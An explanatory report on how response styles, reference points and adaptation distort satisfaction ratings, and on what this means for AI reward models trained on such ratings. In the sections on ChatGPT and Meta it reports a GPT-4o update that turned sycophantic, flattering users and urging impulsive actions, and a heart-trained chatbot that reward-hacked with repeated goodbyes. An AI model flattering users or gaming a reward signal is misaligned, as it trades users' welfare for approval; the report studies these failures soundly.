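# Group differences in rating-scale use and satisfaction ratings of AI systems

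## What does a satisfaction rating of an AI system measure?

A satisfaction rating is a person's report of how satisfied they are with something, in a form that others can count, such as stars, a position on a slider, or a thumb up or down. Companies that build AI systems collect these ratings in large numbers, both to judge new versions of a system and to train it to produce more of what people liked. They usually pool the ratings, treating a 4 from one rater as equivalent to a 4 from another, whether the raters are paid annotators or ordinary users.

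Survey research gives reasons to doubt that a satisfaction rating measures only how well a system serves its users. Cultures and social groups differ in which parts of a scale they favour, what they compare things with, and how far they have adapted to poor conditions. If one group of users rates a chatbot lower than another group does, the chatbot may be serving them worse, or they may rate more strictly or have had better service elsewhere, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

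### Forms of feedback, and how they become training

The most explicit form of feedback is a number on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Some systems learn to predict that number directly. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that estimates users' satisfaction with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results. During training, the model receives a higher reward the closer its estimate is to the satisfaction score.

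Chat products often collect feedback that is simpler than a numerical rating. ChatGPT offers a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a message to attach a heart. Companies also treat behaviour as a kind of rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chat characters, lists among its signals whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

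In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater does not need a rating scale, but the choice does not show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

Training needs a verdict on far more outputs than people will ever rate. Developers therefore build a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs and then stands in for the humans. For pairwise comparisons the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, then

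probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. For a thumb or a heart, the reward model instead estimates the probability that a given answer will receive the press.

A reward model trained on ratings of single answers can be nearly as accurate as one trained on paired choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of paired choices, discarded one answer from each pair, labelled the remaining answers 1 or 0, and trained a reward model on those labels. It lost only about 3% in accuracy at picking the preferred answer. But the labels still came from comparisons, so they didn't reflect each rater's own standard for what deserves a heart, as real reactions do.

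OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model is then trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, developers score them with reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use several signals, and the relative weights affect how the model behaves. The reward model is fitted to numerical ratings, button presses and choices, so anything that changes those can change what the system learns to do.

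### From welfare to a number

Between how well a system serves someone and the number they give it lie several steps:

welfare → felt satisfaction → judgement against a reference point → reported number

Welfare is how well things go for the person, such as whether the tax advice was right or the essay improved. Felt satisfaction is how satisfied the person is before they give a rating. A user may be very satisfied with medical advice that is confident but wrong. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues guidance on official statistics, makes a similar distinction about people's lives as a whole, treating subjective well-being as one component of well-being alongside income, health, safety and social connections. Within subjective well-being, it distinguishes life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life or some aspect of it) from affect (feelings and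 emotional states). A chatbot rating is narrower than either and often judges a single reply, though a heart at the end of a friendly chat may reflect affect more than evaluation.

Adaptation affects the link between welfare and felt satisfaction. People who live with a bad condition may come to mind it less, even though the condition remains. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, stresses that adaptation really changes how people feel and doesn't change how they report their feelings.

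Scale use affects the last step, when the person chooses a number. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* recounts how someone with chronic pain rated it 7 out of 10 on average. After experiencing worse pain from a kidney stone, the same person rated the chronic pain 5, though it had not changed. Researchers use the term "scale recalibration" for such a change in what a person means by a number.

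Reference points are harder to place in the chain above, because a new one can change either what a user feels or only how they report it. A reference point is what the person compares the rated thing with, which for a chatbot could be a rival product, a human expert, last year's version or no help at all. A user who has just tried a better assistant may enjoy the old one less, or may enjoy it just as much but rate it lower because five stars now means something better to them. The rating falls in both cases. Fabian reserves the term "reference point shift" for a change in the feeling and uses "scale norming" for a change in the report alone.

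A person's standards can change considerably between two answers to the same question. *A 'short walk' is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards* reports interviews with cancer patients who filled in the same questionnaire twice. Before treatment, one definition of a short walk was half an hour to an hour; at follow-up, it was about ten minutes. According to *Response shifting*, a review of such interview studies, patients changed their reference group in 152 of 342 repeated answers (44%).

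### Shift and stretch

Scale use, then, is the way a person turns a given level of felt satisfaction into a number. A simple description of it needs two quantities per rater:

r = b + a·s

Here r is the reported number, and s is felt satisfaction, expressed as the number that an average rater would report for the same level of satisfaction. The shift b determines how high the person's ratings are, and the stretch a determines how widely they spread. With s defined this way, the average rater has b = 0 and a = 1. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula for survey questions on happiness and life satisfaction. The two parameters correspond roughly to the response styles that survey researchers study, such as a habit of choosing the ends of a scale.

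Three raters who feel exactly the same might report:

| Felt satisfaction s | Average rater (b = 0, a = 1) | Generous rater (b = 10, a = 1) | Cautious rater (b = 30, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

The generous rater adds ten points to every rating. The cautious rater gives ratings only 20 points apart when satisfaction differs by 40 points, and agrees with the average rater only at 60. Someone who compared the cautious and average raters only on a product rated around 60 would wrongly conclude that they use the scale the same way.

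Benjamin and colleagues asked people 18 questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. When they plotted one demographic group's average answers against another's, the points lay close to a straight line, which supports a linear translation between the two groups' ratings. This result doesn't show that anyone's ratings rise evenly with their feelings, an assumption that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) calls near-universal in well-being research.

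The differences between people were large. Among 3,358 American online workers who answered on a 0–100 scale, a person one standard deviation above average in shift gave ratings about 7.9 points higher. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of stretches lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so the same difference in satisfaction can change one person's ratings four times as much as another's. About half of the variance in shift and nearly 90% of the variance in stretch persisted over a gap of typically seven weeks. The survey asked about well-being and simple pictures, not AI systems, so the differences may not be the same size for a chatbot's feedback buttons.

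When a user rates with a thumb or a heart instead of a number, shift and stretch combine into a single threshold. The user presses when b + a·s exceeds some level k, or equivalently when s exceeds (k − b)/a. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes such thresholds as a person's "reporting function", which maps an experience to one of the available answers. In the data, a user with a high threshold looks like a user who is seldom satisfied.

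### Why the number alone is not enough

A rating of 80 could come from an average rater whose satisfaction is 80, the generous rater whose satisfaction is 70, or the cautious rater whose satisfaction is 100. The rating gives one equation with three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of values fit it.

Collecting more ratings from the same person does not separate their satisfaction from how they use the scale. Ten ratings give ten equations with twelve unknowns, namely b, a and ten levels of satisfaction. For any positive number c and any number d, replacing every s by c·s + d, a by a/c, and b by b − a·d/c leaves every reported number unchanged. A person who is pleased by everything and a person who rates generously can therefore give identical ratings.

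Benjamin and colleagues call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that self-reports have no external standard of known accuracy and that respondents are their own standard. Solving the problem requires either further information, such as answers to questions whose true answer is the same for everyone, or an assumption about what raters have in common.

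Ratings still have value. An OECD paper on revising the organization's guidelines reports a consensus, based on more than a decade of research, that subjective well-being data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy. Problems arise when ratings are used for particular comparisons, especially those between groups.

The problem is confounding, in which a second difference accompanies the one under study and could produce the same result. Fabian's example of differing report habits is a generous teacher and a strict one who would rank the same pieces of work in the same order but give them different grades. If each teaches a different class, the generous teacher's class may well end the year with the higher average, and a head teacher who looks only at averages will attribute to the pupils a difference that came from the marking.

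Random assignment can keep differences in how people use a rating scale from distorting a comparison between groups. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* compares lottery winners with losers. Because chance alone determines who wins, both groups should have similar proportions of generous and strict raters, and the comparison is valid as long as winning does not change how people rate. The same reasoning applies to an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a system to randomly chosen users. The test can show that one version gets higher ratings than another from the same mix of people. This reasoning does not apply to a comparison of users in two countries, because they were not randomly assigned to those countries.

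### Thumbs in ChatGPT, hearts at Meta

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and had made other changes, including to the handling of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

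OpenAI's review before release relied partly on the same sort of evidence. Its A/B tests, which track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The thumbs ratings may have measured momentary satisfaction quite accurately; the harm seems to have come from the gap between satisfaction and welfare. How much of it the thumbs signal caused is uncertain, because OpenAI reports no test that removed only that signal.

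An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentions 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", but to argue that one default personality cannot suit them all. Neither account examines whether users in different cultures press thumbs-up or thumbs-down at different levels of satisfaction.

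Meta's work with hearts is better documented. Han and colleagues wanted a signal with a clear meaning, enough data and some connection to long-term satisfaction. They chose the "Love" reaction partly because it correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. For the reward model, P[Love], the researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10%. They labelled every reply without a heart as 0, so the labels did not distinguish users who disliked an answer from users who never give hearts.

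The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Result in Han and colleagues | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
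| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. Much of the change was in tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a surface feature that is correlated with reward. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

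The significance test treats every prompt as independent, but the experiment assigned users rather than prompts, and one user who habitually gives hearts may supply many prompts. The larger effect would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for this, but the smaller one (p = 0.034) might not be.

Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself. They break their results down by type of conversation, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They do not report results by country, language or any other grouping of users.

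In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues relied less on such signals. They took reward mainly from annotators' pairwise comparisons. They used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help select training examples, after an experiment in which a new version beat its rival about 70% of the time by the reward model's scores while real engagement fell. They found that users often leave a clarifying question unrated and rate the final answer instead, or give the rating at the end of the conversation, around the time they say thank you. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. If ratings also shifted between groups of users, a reward model could use the same shortcut wherever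 the text reveals the group, for instance through its language, but Nie and colleagues report no test for such a shift.

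## Which groups use rating scales differently, and by how much?

Survey researchers mostly study scale use through response styles, which are habits of answering that do not depend on the question. Extreme responding means choosing the ends of a scale, midpoint responding means choosing the middle, and acquiescent responding means agreeing with statements whatever their content. All three differ between countries and between social groups, but the differences are often smaller and less consistent than generalizations about reserved and effusive cultures imply.

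### What each style does to a group's ratings

Suppose that 100 people rate an AI assistant from 1 to 5, and that more of them like it than dislike it: 10 think it deserves a 5, 40 a 4, 30 a 3, 16 a 2 and 4 a 1. With an extreme response style, half of the people at 2 answer 1, and half of those at 4 answer 5. With a midpoint style, half of the people at 2 and half of those at 4 answer 3. With acquiescence, half of the people at 2 and half of those at 3 answer one point higher than they think the assistant deserves. The table also includes a second assistant that more people dislike than like (4 think it deserves a 5, 16 a 4, 30 a 3, 40 a 2 and 10 a 1).

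| How the 100 people answer | Liked assistant: average | Standard deviation | Disliked assistant: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they feel | 3.36 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| Extreme | 3.48 | 1.32 | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| Midpoint | 3.24 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 0.88 |
| Acquiescent | 3.59 | 0.92 | 2.99 | 1.03 |

Extreme responding raises the liked assistant's ratings and lowers the disliked one's, so an extreme group's average can be higher or lower than another group's, depending on the assistant. The gap between the two assistants is 0.96 points in the extreme group and 0.48 in the midpoint group, although both groups feel the same about them. Acquiescence raises both assistants' averages. Extreme responding acts roughly like a stretch by a factor above 1 around the middle of the scale, midpoint responding like a stretch by a factor below 1, and acquiescence mainly like an upward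 shift.

Response styles also create correlations between unrelated traits, because a person who tends to agree will agree with statements about both. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's review, *Response Styles in Survey Research*, gives an example from consumer surveys. Health consciousness and ethnocentrism correlated at 0.28, but only at 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles.

Researchers measure extreme or midpoint responding by counting how often a person picks the ends or the middle of the scale across many unrelated questions. The questions must be unrelated because someone who gives the top mark to ten features of one phone may simply love the phone. To measure acquiescence, researchers pair statements with opposite meanings and count how often a person agrees with both, or they average a person's agreement over a balanced set of statements. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues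 (2009) note in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* that acquiescence and extreme responding cannot be separated if every statement is worded in the same direction.

Studies define response styles differently, which probably causes some of the conflicts between their findings. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* (He, Bartram and colleagues) reports that acquiescence becomes a weak form of extreme responding when researchers count both "agree" and "strongly agree", but is closer to midpoint responding when they count only "agree". Researchers cannot measure any of these styles with a survey that has only one satisfaction question.

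### Differences between countries

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, compared 5,162 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students used seven-point scales to answer 57 questions about school and daily life, including some about satisfaction with their own performance.

| Students in | Number of students | Average midpoint answers, out of 57 (standard deviation) | Average end-of-scale answers, out of 57 (standard deviation) |
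|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 17.0 (7.5) | 13.0 (9.7) |
| Taiwan | 1,357 | 15.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (8.2) |
| Canada | 687 | 12.7 (4.9) | 12.9 (7.4) |
| United States | 2,174 | 11.7 (5.5) | 15.0 (8.0) |

The midpoint column fits the common picture of East Asian moderation. The end-of-scale column fits it less well, because only the Americans stood out, and Canadians used the ends no more than Japanese or Taiwanese students did. The standard deviations are also large compared with the differences between groups. The published test statistics imply that nationality accounts for about 10% of the variance in midpoint answers and 2% of the variance in end-of-scale answers. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen American student would have used the ends more often than a randomly chosen Japanese student in only about 56 of 100 pairs.

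Chen and colleagues also tested whether these habits distort comparisons of averages. They merged the three answers on each side of the midpoint, which left a three-point scale without extremes, and then dropped the midpoint answers too. The share of variance in the answers that lay between countries stayed about the same, averaging 0.20 on the original scale, 0.22 on three points and 0.20 on two. Most differences between East Asian and North American averages were large enough to remain after the correction. Smaller differences were less likely to remain. Canadian and American students differed significantly on 27 of the 57 questions before the correction and on 16 after it.

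This is only partly reassuring. Merging answers and dropping the midpoint address differences in how often people choose the ends or middle of the scale. But a shift that moves people from one side of the scale to the other would remain after both steps and look like a real difference. Such tests also disagree. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* concludes that response styles may partly explain the puzzling order in which countries rank on conscientiousness.

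Scale use also depends on the subject of the question. *Cultural Differences* (Wang, Hempton and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2002 study by Lee and three co-authors, who recruited Chinese, Japanese and American shoppers at supermarkets. The Chinese and Japanese shoppers chose the midpoint more often on questions that involved admitting to a positive emotion. Satisfaction ratings are similar to those questions.

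Studies of more countries make it hard to speak of an "Asian" or a "Western" style. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarizes a survey of 26 countries that Anne-Wil Harzing published in 2006. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle, but those in Malaysia and India showed nearly the reverse pattern, with Taiwan in between. Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans agreed more than northern and western Europeans did. Within eastern Europe, Russia and Poland differed from Bulgaria and Lithuania.

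A commercial study described in Research Live's *Lost in translation?* had a similar result for Japan. Extreme answers were most common in Brazil and Mexico, followed by China, Russia and India, whereas Harzing had found few end-of-scale answers in China and few at the positive end in Russia. The form of the questions may be one reason for such reversals. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006) varied the wording, scale type and answer categories, and found that national differences in response style were not stable across formats.

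Researchers have often attributed the differences to individualism, arguing that people state strong opinions in individualist cultures and avoid conflict in collectivist ones. Chen and colleagues found some support for this within countries, where students who endorsed individualism used the ends of the scale slightly more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24. However, they measured individualism with the same kind of agree–disagree scale, and the average answers were at the agreeing end, so students who often picked 7 would tend to score as more individualist regardless of their views.

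Some European survey results also conflict with the theory. MeasuringU, a user-experience research firm, describes an analysis of consumer surveys about cooking, cleaning and shaving in which people in Italy, Spain and Greece gave more extreme answers than people in Britain, Germany and France, which are more individualist.

The link with collectivism is firmer for acquiescence. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues review several large studies, including a 2005 study by Johnson and three co-authors. Johnson's team measured how often people chose the ends of the scale in 19 countries, and how often they agreed with both of two opposite statements in 10 countries. Double agreement was more common in poorer and more collectivist countries.

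National acquiescence, the tendency of people in some countries to agree with whatever a survey asks, is easy to see in a long questionnaire but has only a minor influence on any one answer. Fischer and colleagues collected country averages on 18 measures of mostly unrelated things, such as anxiety, self-esteem and the fairness of employers. If people in some countries tend to agree with everything, those countries should have high averages on all the measures at once. The average correlation between measures was only 0.096, which is small but above zero. Smith had earlier estimated each country's acquiescence separately from several large surveys, and those estimates correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. The two results are compatible, because if any two single measures correlate at about 0.1, two averages over 10 measures each will correlate at about 0.5, and two averages over 20 measures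 each at about 0.7.

### Differences within groups

Even across very different cultures, most of the variation in response style is between individuals in the same group. Smith and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and measured acquiescence and extreme responding in two question formats. Differences between groups accounted for 25% to 28% of the variance. That share may overstate group differences in response style, because the researchers recruited people through personal networks and real differences of opinion could also have affected the measurements.

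If a quarter of the variance lies between groups, knowing someone's group is little help in predicting how that person rates, but the averages of different groups can still be far apart. The standard deviation of group averages is half that of individuals, and two groups picked at random will typically differ by a little over half an individual standard deviation. With a thousand raters per group, the generous and strict individuals largely cancel out, but the difference between the groups remains however many raters a company adds.

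### Answering in a second language

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people who answer surveys in a second language agree less, choose the ends of the scale less often and choose the midpoint more often than people who answer in their native language. A group that mostly rates a chatbot in English as a second language may therefore seem more lukewarm about it than it is.

*Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004) examined whether a questionnaire's language also changes what people appear to value. Collaborators in 14 countries gave business students a questionnaire in either English or the local language, assigning the versions as randomly as they could. The comparisons covered questions on which local-language answers differed from those of British students. Average answers to the two versions differed significantly in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values, 16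 of 34 about the ideal job, and 5 of 21 about reasons for choosing a course.

Harzing first rescaled each student's answers by that student's own average and spread, so a simple shift or stretch in how students used the scale cannot account for these differences. The language seems to have affected the order in which students ranked their values. The figures probably overstate the effect, though, because Harzing kept only comparisons in which the local-language group differed from the British one. Where that difference was partly due to chance, the English version would probably differ from the local one too.

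In Harzing's later work, summarized in 2022, differences between countries were very slightly smaller with English questionnaires than with native-language ones, and the reduction was statistically significant in only a quarter of the analyses.

### Education and income

Some people simplify a long numerical scale by using only a few of its points. Barrington-Leigh (2024) calls this "focal value rounding" in *The econometrics of happiness*. On a scale from 0 to 10, these respondents consider only 0, 5 and 10. In a Canadian health survey of about 93,000 adults, all three answers were more common among people with less education.

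| Education | Answered 0 | Answered 5 | Answered 10 | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.88% | 9.1% | 26% | 7.83 |
| High school | 0.46% | 5.7% | 22% | 7.97 |
| Post-secondary | 0.27% | 3.7% | 20% | 8.14 |

A real difference in satisfaction is very unlikely to produce this pattern. If less educated people were happier or unhappier than others, they would give more 10s or more 0s, but not both. Difficulty with numbers is a better explanation. Among 15-year-olds in 72 countries, Barrington-Leigh found that students with weaker mathematics scores also chose the three round answers more often.

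No single shift and stretch of the scale can describe the answers of someone who rounds to its lowest, middle or highest point. That person will report a satisfaction of 7 as 5 and a satisfaction of 8 as 10, so a one-point difference in satisfaction becomes a five-point difference in answers. People who answer 9 may even be more satisfied on average than people who answer 10, since many of the 10s come from people who rounded up.

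Barrington-Leigh estimated how many people round their answers to the ends or middle of the scale, using a statistical model that mixes these respondents with those who use the full scale. The estimated share is 14% in Canada and 11% in Australia. Among British workers, it is 28% for ratings of their job and 31% for ratings of their pay, both on seven-point scales.

The effect of rounding on averages depends on where people's feelings lie, because rounding up and rounding down can cancel out. They roughly did for pay, but for job satisfaction, rounding raised the British average from an estimated 5.3 to 5.5. Rounding had a larger effect on the relation between satisfaction and social position. In the Canadian data, a conventional analysis suggests that finishing high school makes people slightly less satisfied when income is held constant. Allowing for rounding makes that effect positive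 and raises the estimated effect of income by 17%.

Barrington-Leigh also re-examined a survey in which Indigenous Canadians reported nearly the same average life satisfaction as other Canadians (7.91 against 8.04), despite living in much worse conditions. Indigenous respondents chose the top answer more often (39%, compared with 24% of the general population), and they also chose the bottom and middle answers more often. Barrington-Leigh concludes that rounding partly explains the apparent equality. From the averages alone, a reader might have inferred that these respondents were unusually content or had adapted to hardship.

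These corrections assume that everyone who uses the full scale has the same thresholds between one answer and the next, so that none of them rate more generously or strictly than others. If less educated people also differ in how generously they rate, the model will count that as a difference in satisfaction.

For other response styles, the review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas finds that less educated and poorer people mostly agree more and use the ends of the scale more, although two of the studies it covers found no effect of education on extreme responding. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, likewise conclude that education, intelligence and occupational status seem to reduce extreme answers. Both reviews call the findings on age and gender inconsistent. The age findings may be inconsistent because the relationship isn't a straight line. One study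 found more extreme answers among both the young and the old than among the middle-aged, and a straight line fitted to such data can slope up or down depending on who is in the sample.

### Ethnic groups in the United States

Several studies in the United States found that Latino respondents used the ends of five-point scales more than white respondents did. One of them, a 1992 study by Marin, Gamba and Marin, also found that Latino respondents agreed more often, and that both tendencies were weaker among those more accustomed to the majority culture. Studies in the 1980s found that Black adolescents chose extreme answers more often than white adolescents, especially at the agreeing end. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a later study that found no support for associating extreme responding with minorities in general, as some researchers have been tempted to do.

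Wang and colleagues analysed an online survey in which 55,623 students at 53 American institutions rated 68 statements about their own leadership on a five-point scale. Asian and Asian American students chose the middle more often and the ends less often than every other group. Their answers differed significantly from those of white students on 53 of the 68 statements, from those of Hispanic students on 64 and from those of Black students on 65.

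The Asian students also had lower average scores for leadership. Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as weaker leadership, and the table of styles above supports their warning, since a habit of choosing the midpoint lowers any average that would otherwise be above it. They could not show that style explains the whole gap, because the survey had no independent measure of leadership.

### Careless answers and poor samples

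Some of what looks like a group's response style comes from people who do not read the questions. A person who clicks "agree" all the way down a page gets the highest possible acquiescence score, even though their answers do not reflect their opinions. If careless respondents are more common in one group, or falsely claim to belong to it, the group will appear to have a response style that its attentive members do not have.

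In one experiment, each respondent saw either a political claim, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, or its negation. Acquiescence here is the gap between the share who accept the claim and the share who reject its negation. The researchers reported that less educated people were more acquiescent, in line with decades of surveys. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) found that this result depended on 14 respondents whose education was recorded as −3105, the survey platform's code for "none of the above". Without those respondents the relation reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared the most acquiescent.

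Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 2,193 people on the same platform and 3,036 people on a better online panel. On the original platform, the average gap was about 12 percentage points and again grew with education. On the better panel, it was about 5 points and had no relation to education, probably because inattentive people on the cheaper original platform also gave false answers about their degrees. Among people who passed every attention check, a question designed to catch people who don't read, the relation with education was weaker but did not quite disappear.

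In a study separate from the work on Meta's hearts, *Understanding Acquiescence Bias*, Han, Mikhailova and colleagues (2026) likewise found that careless responding accounts for part of the link between demographic traits and acquiescence. They also explain that if a check for careless responding tells people to select "agree", someone who agrees with everything will pass without having read it.

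These results weaken the claims about education and acquiescence more than the evidence on focal values, which comes largely from established national surveys rather than cheap online panels. They also matter for any remedy, because a careless answer doesn't reflect how satisfied the person felt, and rescaling it can't recover that information.

### Error, or a culture's way of speaking?

When carelessness and translation don't explain why a group favours the middle of the scale, researchers disagree about whether to treat the habit as measurement error or as part of how people in the group express themselves.

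One argument for treating response styles as error is that, by definition, they are the part of a person's answers that doesn't depend on what the questions ask, so they reveal nothing about a particular product. They also change with trivial circumstances. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people agree more and choose the ends of the scale more on the telephone than in web surveys. Smith and colleagues gave the same people agree–disagree statements and short portraits of a person, asking how similar they were to each portrait. People who agreed with most of the statements were hardly more likely than others to see themselves in most of the portraits. If the habit of agreeing is specific to one question format, it is hard to regard it as a deep cultural trait.

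Extreme responding was more consistent across item types. People who chose the ends of the scale for statements tended to choose them for portraits too, which fits a more general way of expressing oneself.

He and colleagues make the strongest empirical case for that view. Using six waves of an international social survey, they found that countries with more extreme answers had fewer midpoint answers and scored higher on a scale of socially desirable responding, the tendency to present oneself favourably. A single factor accounted for 55% of the variance in these three habits and acquiescence, although acquiescence barely contributed. They compare this factor to a volume button that turns responses up or down.

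They then compared countries' positions on this factor with the personalities of 113,480 working adults in 39 countries. The personality test was forced-choice: people picked the statements most and least like themselves, so there were no scale ends or midpoints to favour. Seven of the 32 personality scales were significantly related to the factor, where chance alone would produce one or two. Countries with "louder" answers scored higher on competitiveness and reliance on data, and lower on modesty, caring and three other traits or preferences.

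The evidence is limited because the relations were between country averages, the test data came from job applicants and employees, and the pattern changed considerably when He and colleagues used other personality tests. But the result is hard to explain if response styles are only a misuse of rating scales.

Differences within ethnic groups also suggest that people pick up a response style from those around them. Wang and colleagues found that Asian American students born in the United States chose the middle of the scale less often than those born abroad, though the difference was significant for only 32 of 68 statements. In Harzing's survey, the response style of Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between those of Malays and people in China.

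Smith and colleagues take a position between these two views. They recommend that researchers always estimate response styles, but remove them only when the style is not part of what the survey is about. Otherwise, they warn, a correction can remove real differences along with the bias.

Even if a response style is a form of communication, a lower satisfaction rating can have two explanations. People in a restrained culture may feel as satisfied as anyone but give a 4 where others would give a 5. Their style is then real, but their ratings still need adjusting before anyone pools them with other people's ratings. Or they may feel less strongly, in which case the 4 is accurate and correcting it would introduce an error. The personality data of He and colleagues fit both explanations, and so do the answers of the supermarket shoppers who chose the midpoint when asked about positive emotions.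 Questions with no emotional content can help distinguish the two. If the same people also avoid the ends of the scale when they rate the darkness of a circle, as in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, restrained feelings cannot be the reason.

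## How do reference points and adaptation change a rating?

Two people who use a scale in the same way can still give different numbers to the same thing, because they compare it with different things or have got used to different conditions. One person's ratings of the same thing can also change over time. Suppose that a household's internet connection drops every evening. The owner rates it 3 out of 10 in the first year and 8 in the fifth, although the connection is as bad as ever. There are several possible explanations:

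- Lower reference point: the owner used to compare the connection with the one at work and now compares it with the neighbours', which is worse.
- Adaptation: the owner has taken up reading in the evenings and no longer minds the cuts.
- Scale recalibration: the owner minds as much as ever, but has since spent a month with no connection at all. That month now counts as a 3, and evening cuts count as an 8.

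Two follow-up questions can distinguish these. One asks the owner to rate the first year again, using today's scale. The other asks how satisfied the owner is today, using the connection at work as the comparison.

| Process behind the 8 | First year, rated again today | Today, compared with the connection at work |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reference point | About 8, or about 3 if the new comparison also changed the owner's feelings | About 3 |
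| Adaptation | About 3 | About 8 |
| Scale recalibration | About 8 | About 8 |

An owner who has adapted remembers being bothered more in the first year than now, and so rates that year a 3 again. An owner who has only recalibrated remembers being bothered just as much then as now, and so gives both years the same rating. Real answers will be less clear-cut, since several processes can occur together and the first question relies on memory.

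### Comparison with one's own group

People mostly compare themselves with others like them, so members of a culture tend to share a standard. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. In their example, a man of 5'9" feels a little tall where the average man is 5'8", while a man of 5'11" feels a little short where the average is 6'0". The shorter man will therefore rate his own height higher than the taller man rates his.

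Heine and colleagues studied whether Japanese people are more interdependent than North Americans, meaning more inclined to see themselves as members of a group than as separate individuals. Most cultural psychologists thought so, but surveys did not support this view. Of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance. The researchers then showed a standard questionnaire to 14 scholars of Japan, none of them psychologists. The scholars leaned towards the expected difference on all 23 statements and were almost unanimous on 16 of them.

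To test whether reference points explained the conflict, the researchers recruited people who knew both cultures: 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan, and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed three versions of the questionnaire. One named no comparison group, one began each statement with "Compared to most Japanese", and one began each statement with "Compared to most North Americans".

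| Comparison | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| None named | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| People from the other country | Canadians higher, by a wider margin | Japanese higher |
| People from one's own country | No significant difference | Canadians higher |

The expected difference appeared clearly only when people compared themselves with the other culture. The Canadians in the last row had lived in Japan for about three years on average and may well have become more interdependent than other Canadians, which could explain their odd result.

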